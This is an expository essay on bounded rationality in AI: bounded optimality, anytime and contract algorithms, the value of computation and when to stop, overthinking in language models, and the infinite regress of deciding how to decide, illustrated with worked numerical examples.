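Here n measures the complexity of the environment, V* is the lowest value the program gets in any environment of that complexity, and kM is the faster machine. The number k must stay the same however hard the problems become.

A sorting program that is always three times slower than the best one meets this standard, with k = 3. A naive method that compares every item with every other does not. It takes about n² steps to sort n items, while good methods take about n log n. That is roughly 100 times as many steps for a thousand items and about 50,000 times as many for a million, so no fixed increase in speed can make up the difference. Russell and Subramanian show that for ordinary problems, where the only aim is a correct answer as soon as possible, their standard matches the usual definition of an optimal algorithm.

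The definition speeds up the machine instead of simply giving the program more time. These programs control when they stop, so extra time would change the problem they have to solve. Russell and Subramanian also use a method for interruptible algorithms to construct programs that meet the looser standard under any form of time pressure.

### Objections to bounded optimality

Critics can object that a standard of rationality should not depend on the agent's hardware. If the machine in the three-procedure example becomes twice as fast, r₃ takes 3.5 seconds and replaces r₂ as the best choice for the six-second deadline, although the task is the same. A critic might prefer to say that r₃ was always the right procedure and that the old machine was too slow to run it in time.

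Philosophers disagree about whether an agent's limits should affect what it ought to do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, some theories treat these limits as irrelevant to norms while others make room for them, and the principle that "ought" implies "can" bears on the dispute. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell says there is no answer to the question of what an agent should do when it cannot calculate what it should do. In his view, one can only ask which configuration would do best on average over the decisions the agent will face. *What Is AI?*, from a later edition of the textbook, is less strict. It still treats perfect rationality as a good starting point for theory, and it uses "limited rationality" to mean acting appropriately when there is too little time for all the computations one would like.

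Russell's reply is convincing for engineers, who must put some program on a particular machine. It also suits psychologists. Lieder and Griffiths argue in *Resource-rational analysis* that models of this kind can reconcile people's impressive mental skills with their apparent irrationality. Russell similarly supports bounded optimality by arguing that, given enough assumptions, one can show that people's apparent mistakes are what we should expect from a program well designed for the limits of human hardware.

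Bounded optimality depends on the chosen set of environments as much as on the machine. If the set contains a single chess position, the best program outputs the right move without searching, because the programmer has already worked it out. The standard favours reasoning programs only when the agent may face far more situations than it can store answers for. Someone also has to decide how probable each situation is, and a program that is best on average may do very badly in a rare one.

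A second objection is that finding the best program may be harder than the task itself. Nobody can test 2 to the power of 67 million chess programs. Even arranging ready-made procedures can be difficult. John Binder proved that if an algorithm can get information about an uncertain deadline only by querying its probability at individual times, the number of queries it needs may grow exponentially with the number of procedures.

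The usual reply is that the designer does this work once, before the agent has to act, and the agent benefits at every decision. This is a good reply for the mail sorter, because its task hardly changes and 1.3 million steps are trivial if it then sorts letters for years. The reply is weaker for an agent that has to learn as it goes, because the search for a better program then runs on the agent's own machine and takes time it needs for acting. Russell and Subramanian's theorem keeps learning outside the agent. They expect that an agent that learns for itself may never settle on one best program, and may have to keep rewriting itself as its program becomes obsolete.

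The third objection concerns the machine's place in the model. Russell and Subramanian's environment changes at every tick according to a rule of the form

state(t + 1) = f(state(t), action(t))

This rule does not include the program's internal state, so the environment changes while the agent thinks, but in the same way whatever the agent is thinking about. Two programs that produce the same actions at the same ticks have the same value, even if one of them makes the processor run so hot that it soon fails. The environment can affect the agent's computation only by sending it percepts. It cannot slow the machine down, cut off its power or corrupt its memory. In the terms of *Embedded Agency*, the game now continues while Alexei thinks, but he is still outside it.

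A modeller can repair some of this by hand, for example by making a battery part of the environment's state and treating full-speed computation as an action that drains it. But the modeller has to foresee each such effect and write it in. M also remains a fixed interpreter, so the model cannot describe an agent that damages its own processor, or one that buys a faster computer and moves its program there.

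## Algorithms that can be interrupted

The best program for the simulated mail sorter ran a short neural network before a longer one, so it usually had an answer when the next letter arrived. Other algorithms always have an answer ready because they start with one and gradually improve it. For example, a program that plans a delivery round can start with any route through the addresses and swap two stops whenever that shortens the route. The driver can set off at any moment with the best route found so far.

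Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, named such methods anytime algorithms. In their example, a robot beside a conveyor belt has to classify each object after it emerges from behind a partition and before it reaches the end of the belt. Objects arrive at irregular intervals, and the longer the robot studies an image, the more likely it is to be right. Dean and Boddy wanted algorithms that the robot could suspend and resume with almost no overhead, that would return some answer whenever it stopped them, and whose answers improved predictably with time.

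Eric Horvitz had already proposed something similar, later known as flexible computation, in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987, posted online in 2013). He observed that theorists of algorithms usually treat a solution as valuable only if the program finishes. He wanted methods whose results gain value steadily with computing time, lose only a little value if that time is cut slightly, and approach the ideal answer given enough time.

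### Performance profiles

A performance profile is a curve that shows how the quality of an algorithm's answer depends on how long it has run. Drawing one requires a measure of quality. For a delivery round, the length of the route is enough. In most chess positions nobody knows the best move, so a programmer might instead have the program play many games at each time limit and count its points.

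Many profiles show diminishing returns, meaning that each extra second adds no more than the one before. Dean and Boddy use this property to divide a processor's time between tasks. Suppose two objects will reach the end of the belt in six seconds. Successive seconds of analysis add 40, 20, 10 and 5 to the expected value of handling object A, and 30, 25, 15 and 5 for object B. If the robot always gives the next second to the object that gains more from it, each object gets three seconds and the total is 140, the highest possible. When the deadlines differ, the robot plans backwards from the last one and, for each moment, considers only the objects that will still be on the belt.

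This rule can fail when returns do not diminish. If analysing A added nothing for three seconds and 100 in the fourth, the robot would never start on A. It would spend all six seconds on B and gain at most 85, although four seconds on A and two on B would gain 155.

The best algorithm also depends on how urgent the decision is. Horvitz describes a program that must decide whether to start a costly treatment for a patient in intensive care. It can estimate the probability of the illness by running many random simulations, which is slow but eventually precise, or by using a simplified model, which gives a rough estimate sooner but then improves little. The simulations are better while the patient is fairly stable. If the patient's oxygen level suddenly drops, the simplified model is better, even though the precision each method reaches in a given time has not changed.

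Dean and Boddy left open how to find the profile of a system built from several anytime algorithms. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys solutions to this and related problems. The main difficulty is that one component's output is often another's input. A robot may build a map from camera images and then plan a route on it, and more planning time won't make up for a bad map. The designer therefore needs a conditional performance profile for the planner, with a separate curve for each quality of map, to choose how to divide, say, ten seconds between mapping and planning.

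| Seconds on the map | Quality of the map | Seconds on the route | Quality of the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 6 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 4 | 0.63 |

The robot has ten seconds to build a map and plan a route, and it should spend four of them on the map. The designer can work out the best division of time for every total in advance and store the results in a table for the robot to look up. But the robot must then know the total before it starts. If someone stops it after three seconds, it has part of a map and no route, even though both components are anytime algorithms.

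### Restarting with twice the time

A contract algorithm must be given its running time in advance, while an interruptible algorithm can return an answer whenever it is stopped. *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) notes that contract algorithms are often easier to design and maintain, but interruptible ones are more convenient to use. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein found a simple way to turn a contract algorithm into an interruptible one.

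The method is to run the contract algorithm with a budget of one second and keep its answer, then start again from scratch with two seconds, then four, then eight, and so on. When interrupted, the program returns the answer from its longest completed run. The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run ends, because the program has spent the time but doesn't yet have that run's answer.

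| Longest completed run (seconds) | Next run would end at (seconds) | Time spent ÷ longest completed run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 15 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 31 | 3.875 |
| 16 | 63 | 3.9375 |

Suppose the interruption comes just before 31 seconds. The program has spent 7 seconds on the three shortest runs, 8 on the run whose answer it returns, and almost 16 on an unfinished run. A contract algorithm given the deadline in advance could have spent all 31 seconds on a single run. In general, after a completed run of 2^k seconds, the next run ends at 2^(k+2) − 1 seconds, so the ratio of elapsed time to the length of the last completed run is at most 4 − 1/2^k, which is always less than four.

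The worst-case ratio is called the acceleration ratio. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) explains it as the extra processor speed needed to make up for not knowing when the interruption will come. On a processor four times as fast, the restarting program always has an answer at least as good as the one a contract algorithm would give on the original processor if it knew the deadline.

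Doubling the budget with each run gives the lowest ratio. If each run is r times as long as the last, the ratio approaches r²/(r − 1), which is 4.5 for r = 1.5, 4 for r = 2 and 4.5 again for r = 3. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999) proved in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* that no sequence of runs on one processor, even an irregular one, has a ratio below four.

Bernstein and colleagues give a proof that covers any number of processors. For one processor, let T(k) be the total time when run k ends. To keep the ratio at or below R, each run must end by R times the length of the run before it:

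T(k + 1) ≤ R · (T(k) − T(k − 1))

If the total time grows by a factor of p in one run, it can grow by a factor of at most R(1 − 1/p) in the next. With R = 4 and p = 2, this limit is 2 again, so the total can keep doubling forever. With R = 3.9 and the same p, the limit falls to 1.95, then 1.90, then 1.85, and after six more runs it is below 1, which is impossible because the total time can't shrink. The limit eventually falls below 1 for any R below 4 and any starting p.

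A designer can reduce the loss with more hardware or more information. Bernstein and colleagues' formula gives a best ratio of about 2.6 with two processors and 1.4 with ten, approaching 1 as the number grows. In *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice*, Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024) consider a program that has a prediction of when it will be interrupted. If the prediction is 60 minutes, the program can time its doubling so that a 30-minute run ends exactly then. The ratio is 2 if the prediction is right and at most 4 if it is wrong. But if the interruption comes a second early, the program has only the answer from its 15-minute run, and the ratio is almost 4. A probability distribution over interruption times is safer to rely on. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a program with one can always achieve an average ratio of about 2.77.

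### One program for many kinds of time pressure

Russell and Subramanian use the doubling method to build universal programs. The designer finds a good program for each of the fixed deadlines 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the universal program runs them in order. The result meets their looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which allows the program a faster machine. It meets this standard under known deadlines, uncertain deadlines and penalties per second.

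The three procedures in the earlier example have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The best choice is to run nothing if the deadline is one second, r₁ if it is two, r₁ again if it is four and r₃ if it is eight. On a machine four times as fast, the universal program produces an answer of quality 0.2 after 0.5 seconds and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. On the original machine, no program can produce an answer before 2 seconds or one of quality 0.7 before 7 seconds. The universal program on the faster machine is therefore at least as good at every moment as any program on the original, and the designer doesn't need to know when the deadline will fall.

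The program still needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal marks the deadline, the program stops then. If each second incurs a penalty, the designer has to specify the quality at which the program should stop, which Russell and Subramanian, following Simon, call an aspiration level. With a penalty of 0.05 per second, that level would be 0.7, the quality of the best single procedure.

The factor of four applies only if the component programs are already the best for their deadlines. If some of them need a machine three times as fast to match the best, the universal program may need one twelve times as fast. In the mail-sorting simulation, a universal program on a machine four times as fast sorted more letters, and sorted them more accurately, than the best sequence at every arrival rate. This confirms the guarantee, but because the universal program had faster hardware, it doesn't show that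 the program is the better choice for a sorter whose arrival rate is known.

The guarantee also requires that delay never change how the actions rank, though it may make all of them less valuable. The traveller's taxi breaks this condition because the better route changes while she studies the map. A universal program can therefore handle any penalty for delay or deadline of the kinds Russell and Subramanian consider, but not a world in which its answer goes out of date while it runs.

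### When a partial answer is worthless

Some computations produce nothing useful until they finish. Their profile is zero up to a certain time and then jumps to its full height, which Dean and Boddy call "one-shot improvement". Restarting such a computation with larger budgets can delay its result. Suppose a contract algorithm needs a budget of 9 seconds to produce anything useful. If the budget starts at 1 second and doubles with each restart, the 8-second run fails and the 16-second run ends 31 seconds after the start. An interruption at 30 seconds leaves the program with no useful result, although a single 9-second run would have finished long before.

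An algorithm's average performance can improve steadily with time even if each run produces nothing until it finishes. An agent trying the combinations of a safe one by one has a 50 per cent chance of having opened it halfway through the list. Averaged over many safes, the performance profile is a straight line, although at any given moment each agent has either the whole contents of a safe or nothing. The average is enough for deciding how much time to spend on the safe, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will have a result when it is interrupted.

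Dean and Boddy accept that one-shot procedures work well if the available time varies little and the robot seldom has anything else to deal with. A designer can then choose a procedure that fits the usual time and add a default action for the rare occasions when it doesn't finish.

### When the interruption brings news

The anytime algorithms described so far work on a fixed problem, and interrupting one only makes it return its current answer. Dean and Boddy briefly consider what happens when the world changes during the calculation. If a robot photographs an object early, it has longer to think, but the photograph is older by the time the robot acts. They suggest making the value of an answer depend on both the thinking time and the age of the observation. This accounts for observations that gradually go out of date, but not for a message that changes the problem halfway through the calculation.

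Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested both kinds of interruption on reasoning models, language models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The tests used programming tasks and mathematics problems, which ranged from school exercises to competition questions. For each problem, they first let the model reason to the end. They then cut that reasoning off at points between 10 and 90 per cent of its length, inserted an interruption and let the model continue.

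When the models had to answer immediately after an interruption, they behaved much like anytime algorithms, and later interruptions generally led to more accurate answers. But on harder problems, early interruptions sometimes led to answers up to ten times as long as usual, because the models continued reasoning in the answer. In programming tasks, they often did this in code comments. A profile that counts only the tokens before the answer therefore understates how long the models take.

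Asking models to hurry on easy tasks shortened the reasoning of most of them with little loss of accuracy. On competition mathematics and programming, however, some models stopped reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer, which lowered accuracy by up to 30 per cent. Wu and colleagues call this "panic", and count a case when the model ends its reasoning after using less than 1 per cent of its remaining space.

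Wu and colleagues tested interruptions with new information by altering each problem and then sending a correction midway. In one programming task, the altered problem gave a range of scores starting at 0, and the correction changed the starting score to 1. Accuracy fell by up to 60 per cent when corrections came late. Often the model questioned the correction and kept working from the original statement, even though its instructions had told it to expect updates. The researchers then added a short passage after the correction, written as if by the model, stating that it had verified the update. This removed the loss on the two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on the harder tasks. Much of the original loss therefore came from how the models treated the correction, rather than from difficulty in revising their work.

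The main tests used fairly small open-weight models from 2025, since commercial services do not let outsiders insert text into a model's reasoning. The exact percentages may not apply to today's much stronger models. The experiment also shows how much earlier work remains useful after the problem changes, which a performance profile for a fixed problem leaves out. A program that restarts after a correction at the 90 per cent mark does about 190 per cent of the original work. With the added passage, one model, GPT-OSS, never needed more than 110 per cent on the programming tasks, and its accuracy was about the same whenever the correction came.

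## The value of a further computation and when to stop

An anytime algorithm has an answer ready whenever it is stopped, but it still needs a rule for when to stop. One rule is to estimate how much a further step of computation would improve the decision, and stop when the improvement is worth less than the time the step takes. I. J. Good suggested guiding chess programs this way in 1968, and in the late 1980s researchers worked out the details for medical decisions and game-playing programs.

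### Gains from changing one's mind

Suppose an airline planner can keep the current timetable, which is worth 0.5 for certain, or switch to a new one. The new timetable is worth 0.8 if its connections work and nothing if they don't, and she thinks both equally likely. Its expected value is 0.4, so she would keep the current timetable if she had to choose now.

A computer simulation would settle whether the connections work. If they do, she will switch and get 0.8, and if they don't, she will keep the current timetable and get 0.5. With the simulation she therefore expects 0.65, which is 0.15 more than she would get by choosing now. She should run it if it costs less than 0.15, and otherwise choose at once. In general,

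value of computation = expected utility of the action chosen afterwards − expected utility of the action one would take now − cost of the computation

A computation has positive value only if it might change what the agent does. If the current timetable were worth 0.75, the simulation would be worth only 0.025 before subtracting its computational cost, because switching could gain little. The simulation's value in this example would be highest, at 0.2, if the current timetable were worth 0.4, the same as the new one on average.

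Russell and Wefald apply this idea to games in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989). They assume that the cost of a computation depends only on how long it takes, according to Liu's *Rational Metareasoning* (1999), which summarises a chapter of their later book. This treats the time spent computing as an equal deduction from the value of every action.

In *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989) model delay as affecting some outcomes more than others. In their example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and a program has to recommend whether to put her on a ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure, she may have a cardiac arrest without it. If she isn't, the ventilator may mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. The program should recommend the ventilator if the probability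 of respiratory failure is above a threshold.

Delay can move this threshold. Suppose ventilating a patient with respiratory failure is worth 80 if done at once, and leaving the patient untreated is worth 20. For a patient without respiratory failure, ventilation is worth 70 and no ventilation is worth 100. The threshold is then a one-third probability of respiratory failure. If a delay reduces the value of treating respiratory failure from 80 to 50, the threshold rises to one half. A patient with a 40 per cent probability of respiratory failure should therefore go on the ventilator now, but not after the delay.

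The program calculates the probability from a network of 37 linked medical variables. This is slow, but the program can find upper and lower bounds early and then narrow them. In a typical case, on a computer of the time, the gap between the bounds halved every 36 seconds. If the threshold stays at one third and the bounds have reached 0.4 and 0.65, the program should stop, because more computation can't change the recommendation. Horvitz and colleagues found that the program could often settle the decision long before it finished the calculation.

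### Choosing which moves to examine in Othello

A game-playing program has to decide where to search as well as when to stop. Suppose its best move so far has an estimated value of α, and it could spend a moment examining another move. The examination helps only if it raises that move's estimate above α, so its expected gain is

∫ p(x) · (x − α) dx, for all x above α

where p(x) is the probability density of the new estimate x. In the timetable example, this comes to 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.15. A similar formula covers further examination of the current best move, which helps only if its estimate falls below that of the second-best.

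Russell and Wefald's program repeatedly takes the search step with the highest expected gain after subtracting its cost. When no step has a positive net value, it plays the move that looks best. They tested it at Othello against alpha-beta search, a standard method that examines all lines of play to a fixed depth except those that cannot affect the choice of move. Both programs judged positions in the same way, but Russell and Wefald's won convincingly and examined far fewer positions.

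Around 1990, Russell described an improved version in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (posted online in 2013). The earlier program had to examine all the replies to a move or none of them, while the new one could stop after a few. Russell adjusted the cost of time so that the new program would play at least as well as alpha-beta at each depth.

| Depth of alpha-beta search | Wins for Russell's program | Wins for alpha-beta | Positions examined by Russell's program | Positions examined by alpha-beta |
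|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

At depth 6, Russell's program examined about one sixtieth as many positions as its opponent. Eight games are too few to show that it played better, but the difference in search effort is too large to be an accident. The table lists only the number of positions, so it leaves out the time the program spent deciding which ones to examine.

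### When looking one step ahead is not enough

Russell and Wefald's program values each search step as if it were the last before the move. They acknowledge that this assumption is untenable in general. It fails when several computations are worthless individually but valuable together.

Suppose the airline's current timetable is worth 0.5, and the new one is worth 0.9 if the crews and the aircraft can both be in the right places and 0 otherwise. The planner can check the crews and the aircraft separately. Each check reduces her payoff by 0.02 and has an even chance of a good result, independently of the other. A good result from one check raises the expected value of the new timetable to 0.45, which is still less than 0.5. Neither check can change her choice by itself, so if she looks only one step ahead, she will run neither and keep the current timetable.

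But there is a one-in-four chance that both results are good, in which case she gains 0.4 by switching. The two checks together are therefore worth 0.1 before costs, which are at most 0.04, so she stops too early by looking only one step ahead.

Another common simplification is to assume that each computation changes the estimated value of only one action. Suppose the current and new timetables are again worth 0.5 and 0.4, and a forecast of fuel prices would raise or lower both values by 0.2. The forecast is worthless because it can't change which timetable is better. But if the planner considered only its effect on the new timetable, she would think that the new timetable's value might rise to 0.6 and overtake the current one's. She would then value the forecast at 0.05 and might waste time on it.

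Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, avoid both simplifications by treating the choice of computations as a sequential decision problem. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model for choosing a series of steps under uncertainty. The state is the list of results so far. At each state the agent can run another computation, which costs c and adds a result to the list, or stop and take the action that now looks best. The value of a plan is

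V = E[value of the action that looks best at the end − c × number of computations]

where E is the average over possible results. The planner can find the best plan by working backwards. If the crews fit, checking the aircraft leads to 0.9 or 0.5 with equal probability, which averages 0.68 after the cost and is better than stopping at 0.5. Before the crew check, she therefore expects 0.68 or 0.5 with equal probability, minus 0.02. The result is 0.57, so she should begin.

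Hay and colleagues prove that looking one step ahead never makes an agent continue when it should stop, provided it correctly estimates what each computation might show. Computing once more and then stopping is a possible plan, so if it is better than stopping now, the best plan must be too. They also prove that if an agent looking one step ahead would stop now and after any further results it could get, then stopping now is best. The timetable doesn't meet this condition, because the planner would want to check the aircraft once she knew that the crews fitted.

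They also give an upper limit on how many computations an agent following the best plan should expect to run, which is the value of learning everything relevant at no cost, divided by c. For the timetable, the limit is 0.1 ÷ 0.02 = 5, and the planner expects to run 1.5 checks.

The actual number of computations can be much higher than the expected number. Suppose an agent simulates an action that succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, and stops when it has seen two more successes than failures, or two more failures than successes. The counts may keep returning to a tie, and the agent may spend more on deciding than the decision was worth. It is still rational to run each simulation at the time, because the resources the agent has already used don't affect the value of the next one.

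### Monitoring and approximation

The same approach can determine when to stop an anytime algorithm. A particular run may go better or worse than the algorithm's performance profile predicts. Suppose a program starts with a rough delivery route. Each minute of computation costs 2 euros and has an even chance of improving the route by one level. Going from rough to good saves 6 euros, and going from good to excellent saves another 3.

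A dispatcher who has to set the running time in advance should choose two minutes, for an expected net saving of 1.25 euros. If she can look at the route every minute, she should stop as soon as it is good, because another minute would save an average of only 1.50 euros. This raises her expected net saving to 2 euros. The running time still averages two minutes, but it now depends on how soon a good route appears.

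Eric Hansen and Shlomo Zilberstein developed a method for problems of this kind in 2001. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, by Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, describes it as using dynamic programming to look more than one step ahead for a single decision.

With many actions and possible results, working backwards from every ending takes too long. Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" rule, which evaluates any number of further computations, but only about one action at a time. It would find the plan to check both crews and aircraft, because both checks concern the new timetable. In simulated choices among 25 actions, it clearly outperformed the short-sighted rule, which soon reached a point where no single computation could change its choice.

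Hay and colleagues also used the Go program Pachi to test a rule based on the value of computation. Pachi chose a move by simulating thousands of games, and it used a method from the mathematics of slot machines to decide which move to simulate next. A gambler loses money on every pull of a bad machine, so that method soon avoids options that look poor. But simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, and may be worthwhile if the result could change which move Pachi plays. The slot-machine method also has no rule for when to stop simulating and play.

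The new version stopped searching when another simulation was worth too little, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a small board, with a budget of 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64 per cent of its games against the original. Stopping early helped most at intermediate budgets. It led to badly chosen moves when the budget was small, and the simulations it saved added little to later moves when the budget was large.

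### Can an agent know the value of a computation before running it?

The planner knew the possible results of her simulation and how likely each one was, but an agent starting a difficult calculation often knows neither. If it can learn these only by running the calculation, estimating the calculation's value first saves no time.

Lin and colleagues study when agents that plan as they act should stop to think, using examples such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. At each moment, the rover either takes the action its current plan recommends or runs its planning program for another step. Their exact method for finding the best times to think lists all the states that the planning program would pass through. This may require running the program to the end, so the rover would finish planning before it had decided whether to plan.

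An agent can estimate the value of a further computation by learning how much similar computations have helped in the past. Horvitz and colleagues suggest that a medical program use its idle time to practise on simulated cases and record how quickly its bounds narrow. Russell and Subramanian explain that Russell and Wefald also did part of the work in advance, which let their system estimate the effects of individual computations efficiently.

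In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues tested how accurate learned estimates can be. Their method starts from two quantities that are fairly easy to calculate: the gain from one more computation if the agent then had to act, and the gain from learning everything relevant at once. Leaving costs aside, the real gain from computing further should lie between these two values, which are 0 and 0.1 for the timetable with two checks. The program learns from practice problems how much weight to give each quantity and how much to subtract for the cost of future computations.

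The learned rule was tested on choices among two to five actions, with at most 24 computations before each choice. These problems were small enough to calculate the best possible plan. The learned rule averaged 0.654, or 99.1 per cent of the best possible score of 0.660. A rule that looked one step ahead scored 0.60, and one that always computed for as long as it could scored 0.20. The learned rule needed about 10,000 practice problems for each setting, while a general-purpose neural network scored only 0.58 after more than 200,000.

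In a simpler test, Callaway and colleagues found that looking one step ahead works well when the cost of computation is high. At a cost of 0.1 per step, the gain from a single computation alone predicted the true value perfectly. At 0.001 per step, the gain from learning everything mattered more, because the cost was low enough to justify a long series of computations.

These results answer the objection for agents that face many similar problems, such as a program that plays thousands of games, but not for an agent with an unfamiliar problem. The estimates also have to be quick to make, since making them uses up the agent's time too.

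### Thinking time in chess

People also seem to have a sense of when thinking is worthwhile. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) studied a large set of online games. They estimated the value of thinking in each position with Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. According to the chess.com article *Science of Chess*, they compared the move Stockfish chose after a very shallow search with the one it chose after a search to depth 15, using the deeper search to judge how much better the second move was. If both searches led to the same move, further thought had no value by this measure.

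Chess players spent longer on positions where thinking was more valuable, as measured by how much Stockfish gained from a deeper search. They also thought for longer when they had more time available, especially in those positions. This suggests that they could partly tell which positions deserved more thought, without knowing what a deeper search would find. It doesn't show that they stopped at the best moment, because a person's gain from another minute may differ greatly from Stockfish's gain from a deeper search.

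In a chess study reported by the news site Silicon Canals, players with more total time made better moves, but they chose the best move less often when they spent longer deciding. This is probably because players spend longer on harder positions, so a simple comparison of quick and slow moves would wrongly suggest that thinking made them play worse.

### Overthinking in language models

The same difficulty arises in studying whether language models reason for too long. If a model's longest answers are most often wrong, the reason may be that those questions were harder. A better test varies the amount of reasoning on the same questions. Wu and colleagues did this with interruptions and found that more reasoning generally helped.

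Extra reasoning does not help every model on every task. Baig and colleagues' *TASTE* (2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Fable 5 improved when it had more computing time to reason, but the other models used the extra time with no measurable benefit.

A model that becomes less accurate as it reasons longer about the same question has a different kind of failure. If time and resources are ignored, an ideal reasoner can't expect to do worse by computing more, because it could disregard the results. Callaway and colleagues rely on this when they assume that the expected quality of a decision rises steadily with the number of computations. If a model tends to abandon correct answers as it reasons, a further computation can have negative value even when it uses no time or resources, and making the model faster or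 cheaper would not help.

In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024) trained three small models using their reward, which weighs the benefit of reasoning against its length. They had each model write four chains of reasoning per question, then trained it on the correct chain with the highest reward.

A penalty based on the logarithm of the reasoning's length worked better than one proportional to the length. At the chosen penalty level, doubling the length is worthwhile only if it raises the probability of the right answer by at least 7 per cent of its previous value, for example from 50 to about 54 per cent. The same threshold applies whether the reasoning grows from 50 tokens to 100 or from 500 to 1,000.

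The models trained with the charge wrote 20 to 27 per cent fewer tokens than similarly trained models without it, and were about as accurate. With Llama 3 8B, the average length fell from 120 tokens to 96 and accuracy stayed at 64 per cent. Even the models trained without the charge wrote less on easy questions than on hard ones.

### Choosing experiments

In AI development, a single experiment may use an expensive processor for hours, so choosing a good experiment matters more than saving a few words of reasoning. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight research tasks, such as selecting training data and making models resistant to harmful prompts. The model being tested designed each experiment and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent wrote and ran the code. The model could read measurements during an experiment and cancel it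 if it looked unpromising. Each attempt had a budget of 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor and 120 hours overall.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and budgets, and used the best human attempt at each task for comparison. They measured how much processor time a model needed to match a given result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. At that rate, it would take about 17 hours to match a result that took an expert 40 hours. The estimate of 2.3 is uncertain because there were so few tasks, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

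Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. Their final results relative to the experts' have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023. The recent acceleration is therefore in how quickly models reach good results, not in how good their final results are.

TasteVal limits experiments but barely limits thinking about them. Models could write any number of tokens within the 120 hours, and none counted towards the processor budget. Each attempt continued until one of the budgets ran out, so the models had to choose which experiments to run and when to abandon them, but never had to decide whether the whole project was still worth continuing.

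## Does deciding how long to think lead to an infinite regress?

Russell and Wefald's Othello program spent part of its time deciding which positions to examine. A more careful program might first decide how long to spend on that, and before that how long to spend deciding how long. Economists and philosophers have asked whether a rational agent that counts the cost of thinking could ever start. The argument that it could not has four steps:

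1. A rational agent chooses the best of its options.
2. Deliberation has a cost, so the agent must also choose the best way to deliberate, including how long.
3. Choosing the best way to deliberate is itself deliberation, with its own cost.
4. The agent must therefore first choose the best way to make that choice, and so on without end.

If every stage has to come before the one it governs, there is no first stage, and no deliberation can rationally begin.

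*Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) gives the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year. At first, her options are sums of money. Once she considers the time and effort that thinking takes, her options also include methods for choosing a sum, then methods for choosing a method, and so on.

Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, suspected in 1954 that treating calculation as an act to be decided on would lead to an endless regress. In 1975 the economist Sidney Winter warned that an optimisation that covers its own costs may run into logical difficulties of self-reference. In *Why Bounded Rationality?*, Conlisk (1996) writes the regress as P, F(P), F(F(P)) and so on, where P is the original problem and F adds the cost of solving the problem in brackets. He knew of only three works that discussed it in any detail: *Infinite Regressions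 in the Optimizing Theory of Decision* by Mongin and Walliser (1988), *Deciding How to Decide* by Holly Smith (1991) and *How to Decide How to Decide How to* by Lipman (1991).

The physicist Edward Fredkin described a related paradox. The more equally attractive two options seem, the harder it is to choose between them, but the less the choice can matter. A couple may reject a bad flat in a minute and then spend weeks choosing between two that are almost equally good. They could limit their time to suit what is at stake, but they have to compare the flats to find that out. If the flats seem equal because the couple know both well, they should toss a coin. But if they know little about either, a survey might reveal a leaking roof and be well worth its price. Telling these situations apart also takes thought, as step 3 implies.

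### When each level costs less than the one below

Infinitely many levels of deliberation can take a finite amount of time. Suppose the woman saving for retirement would need 100 minutes to decide how much to save without a plan. Suppose also that planning any task takes a tenth as long as the task would take unplanned, and shortens it by 30 per cent. A 10-minute plan then saves her 30 minutes. If she first spends 1 minute planning how to plan, the plan takes 7 minutes instead of 10.

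| Levels of planning | Minutes on the decision | Minutes on planning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| 2 | 70 | 8 | 78 |
| 3 | 70 | 7.8 | 77.8 |
| No limit | 70 | 7.78 | 77.78 |

In general, let c be the time the decision takes without a plan. Let r be the time planning takes, as a fraction of the work it organises, and s the fraction of that work it saves. With unlimited levels,

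total time = c(1 − s)/(1 − r)

This is finite if r is less than 1, and going up a level is worthwhile if s is greater than r. But nearly all the gain comes from the first plan, which saves a net 20 minutes. The next level saves 2 minutes, and the one after that saves 12 seconds.

If starting each level also takes half a minute, the third level takes more time than it saves, and she should stop at two. Computers also have a minimum time per level, because no computation takes less than one step. If a processor carries out a billion steps a second and each level takes a tenth of the time of the one below, a 100-minute problem leaves less than one step for the thirteenth level.

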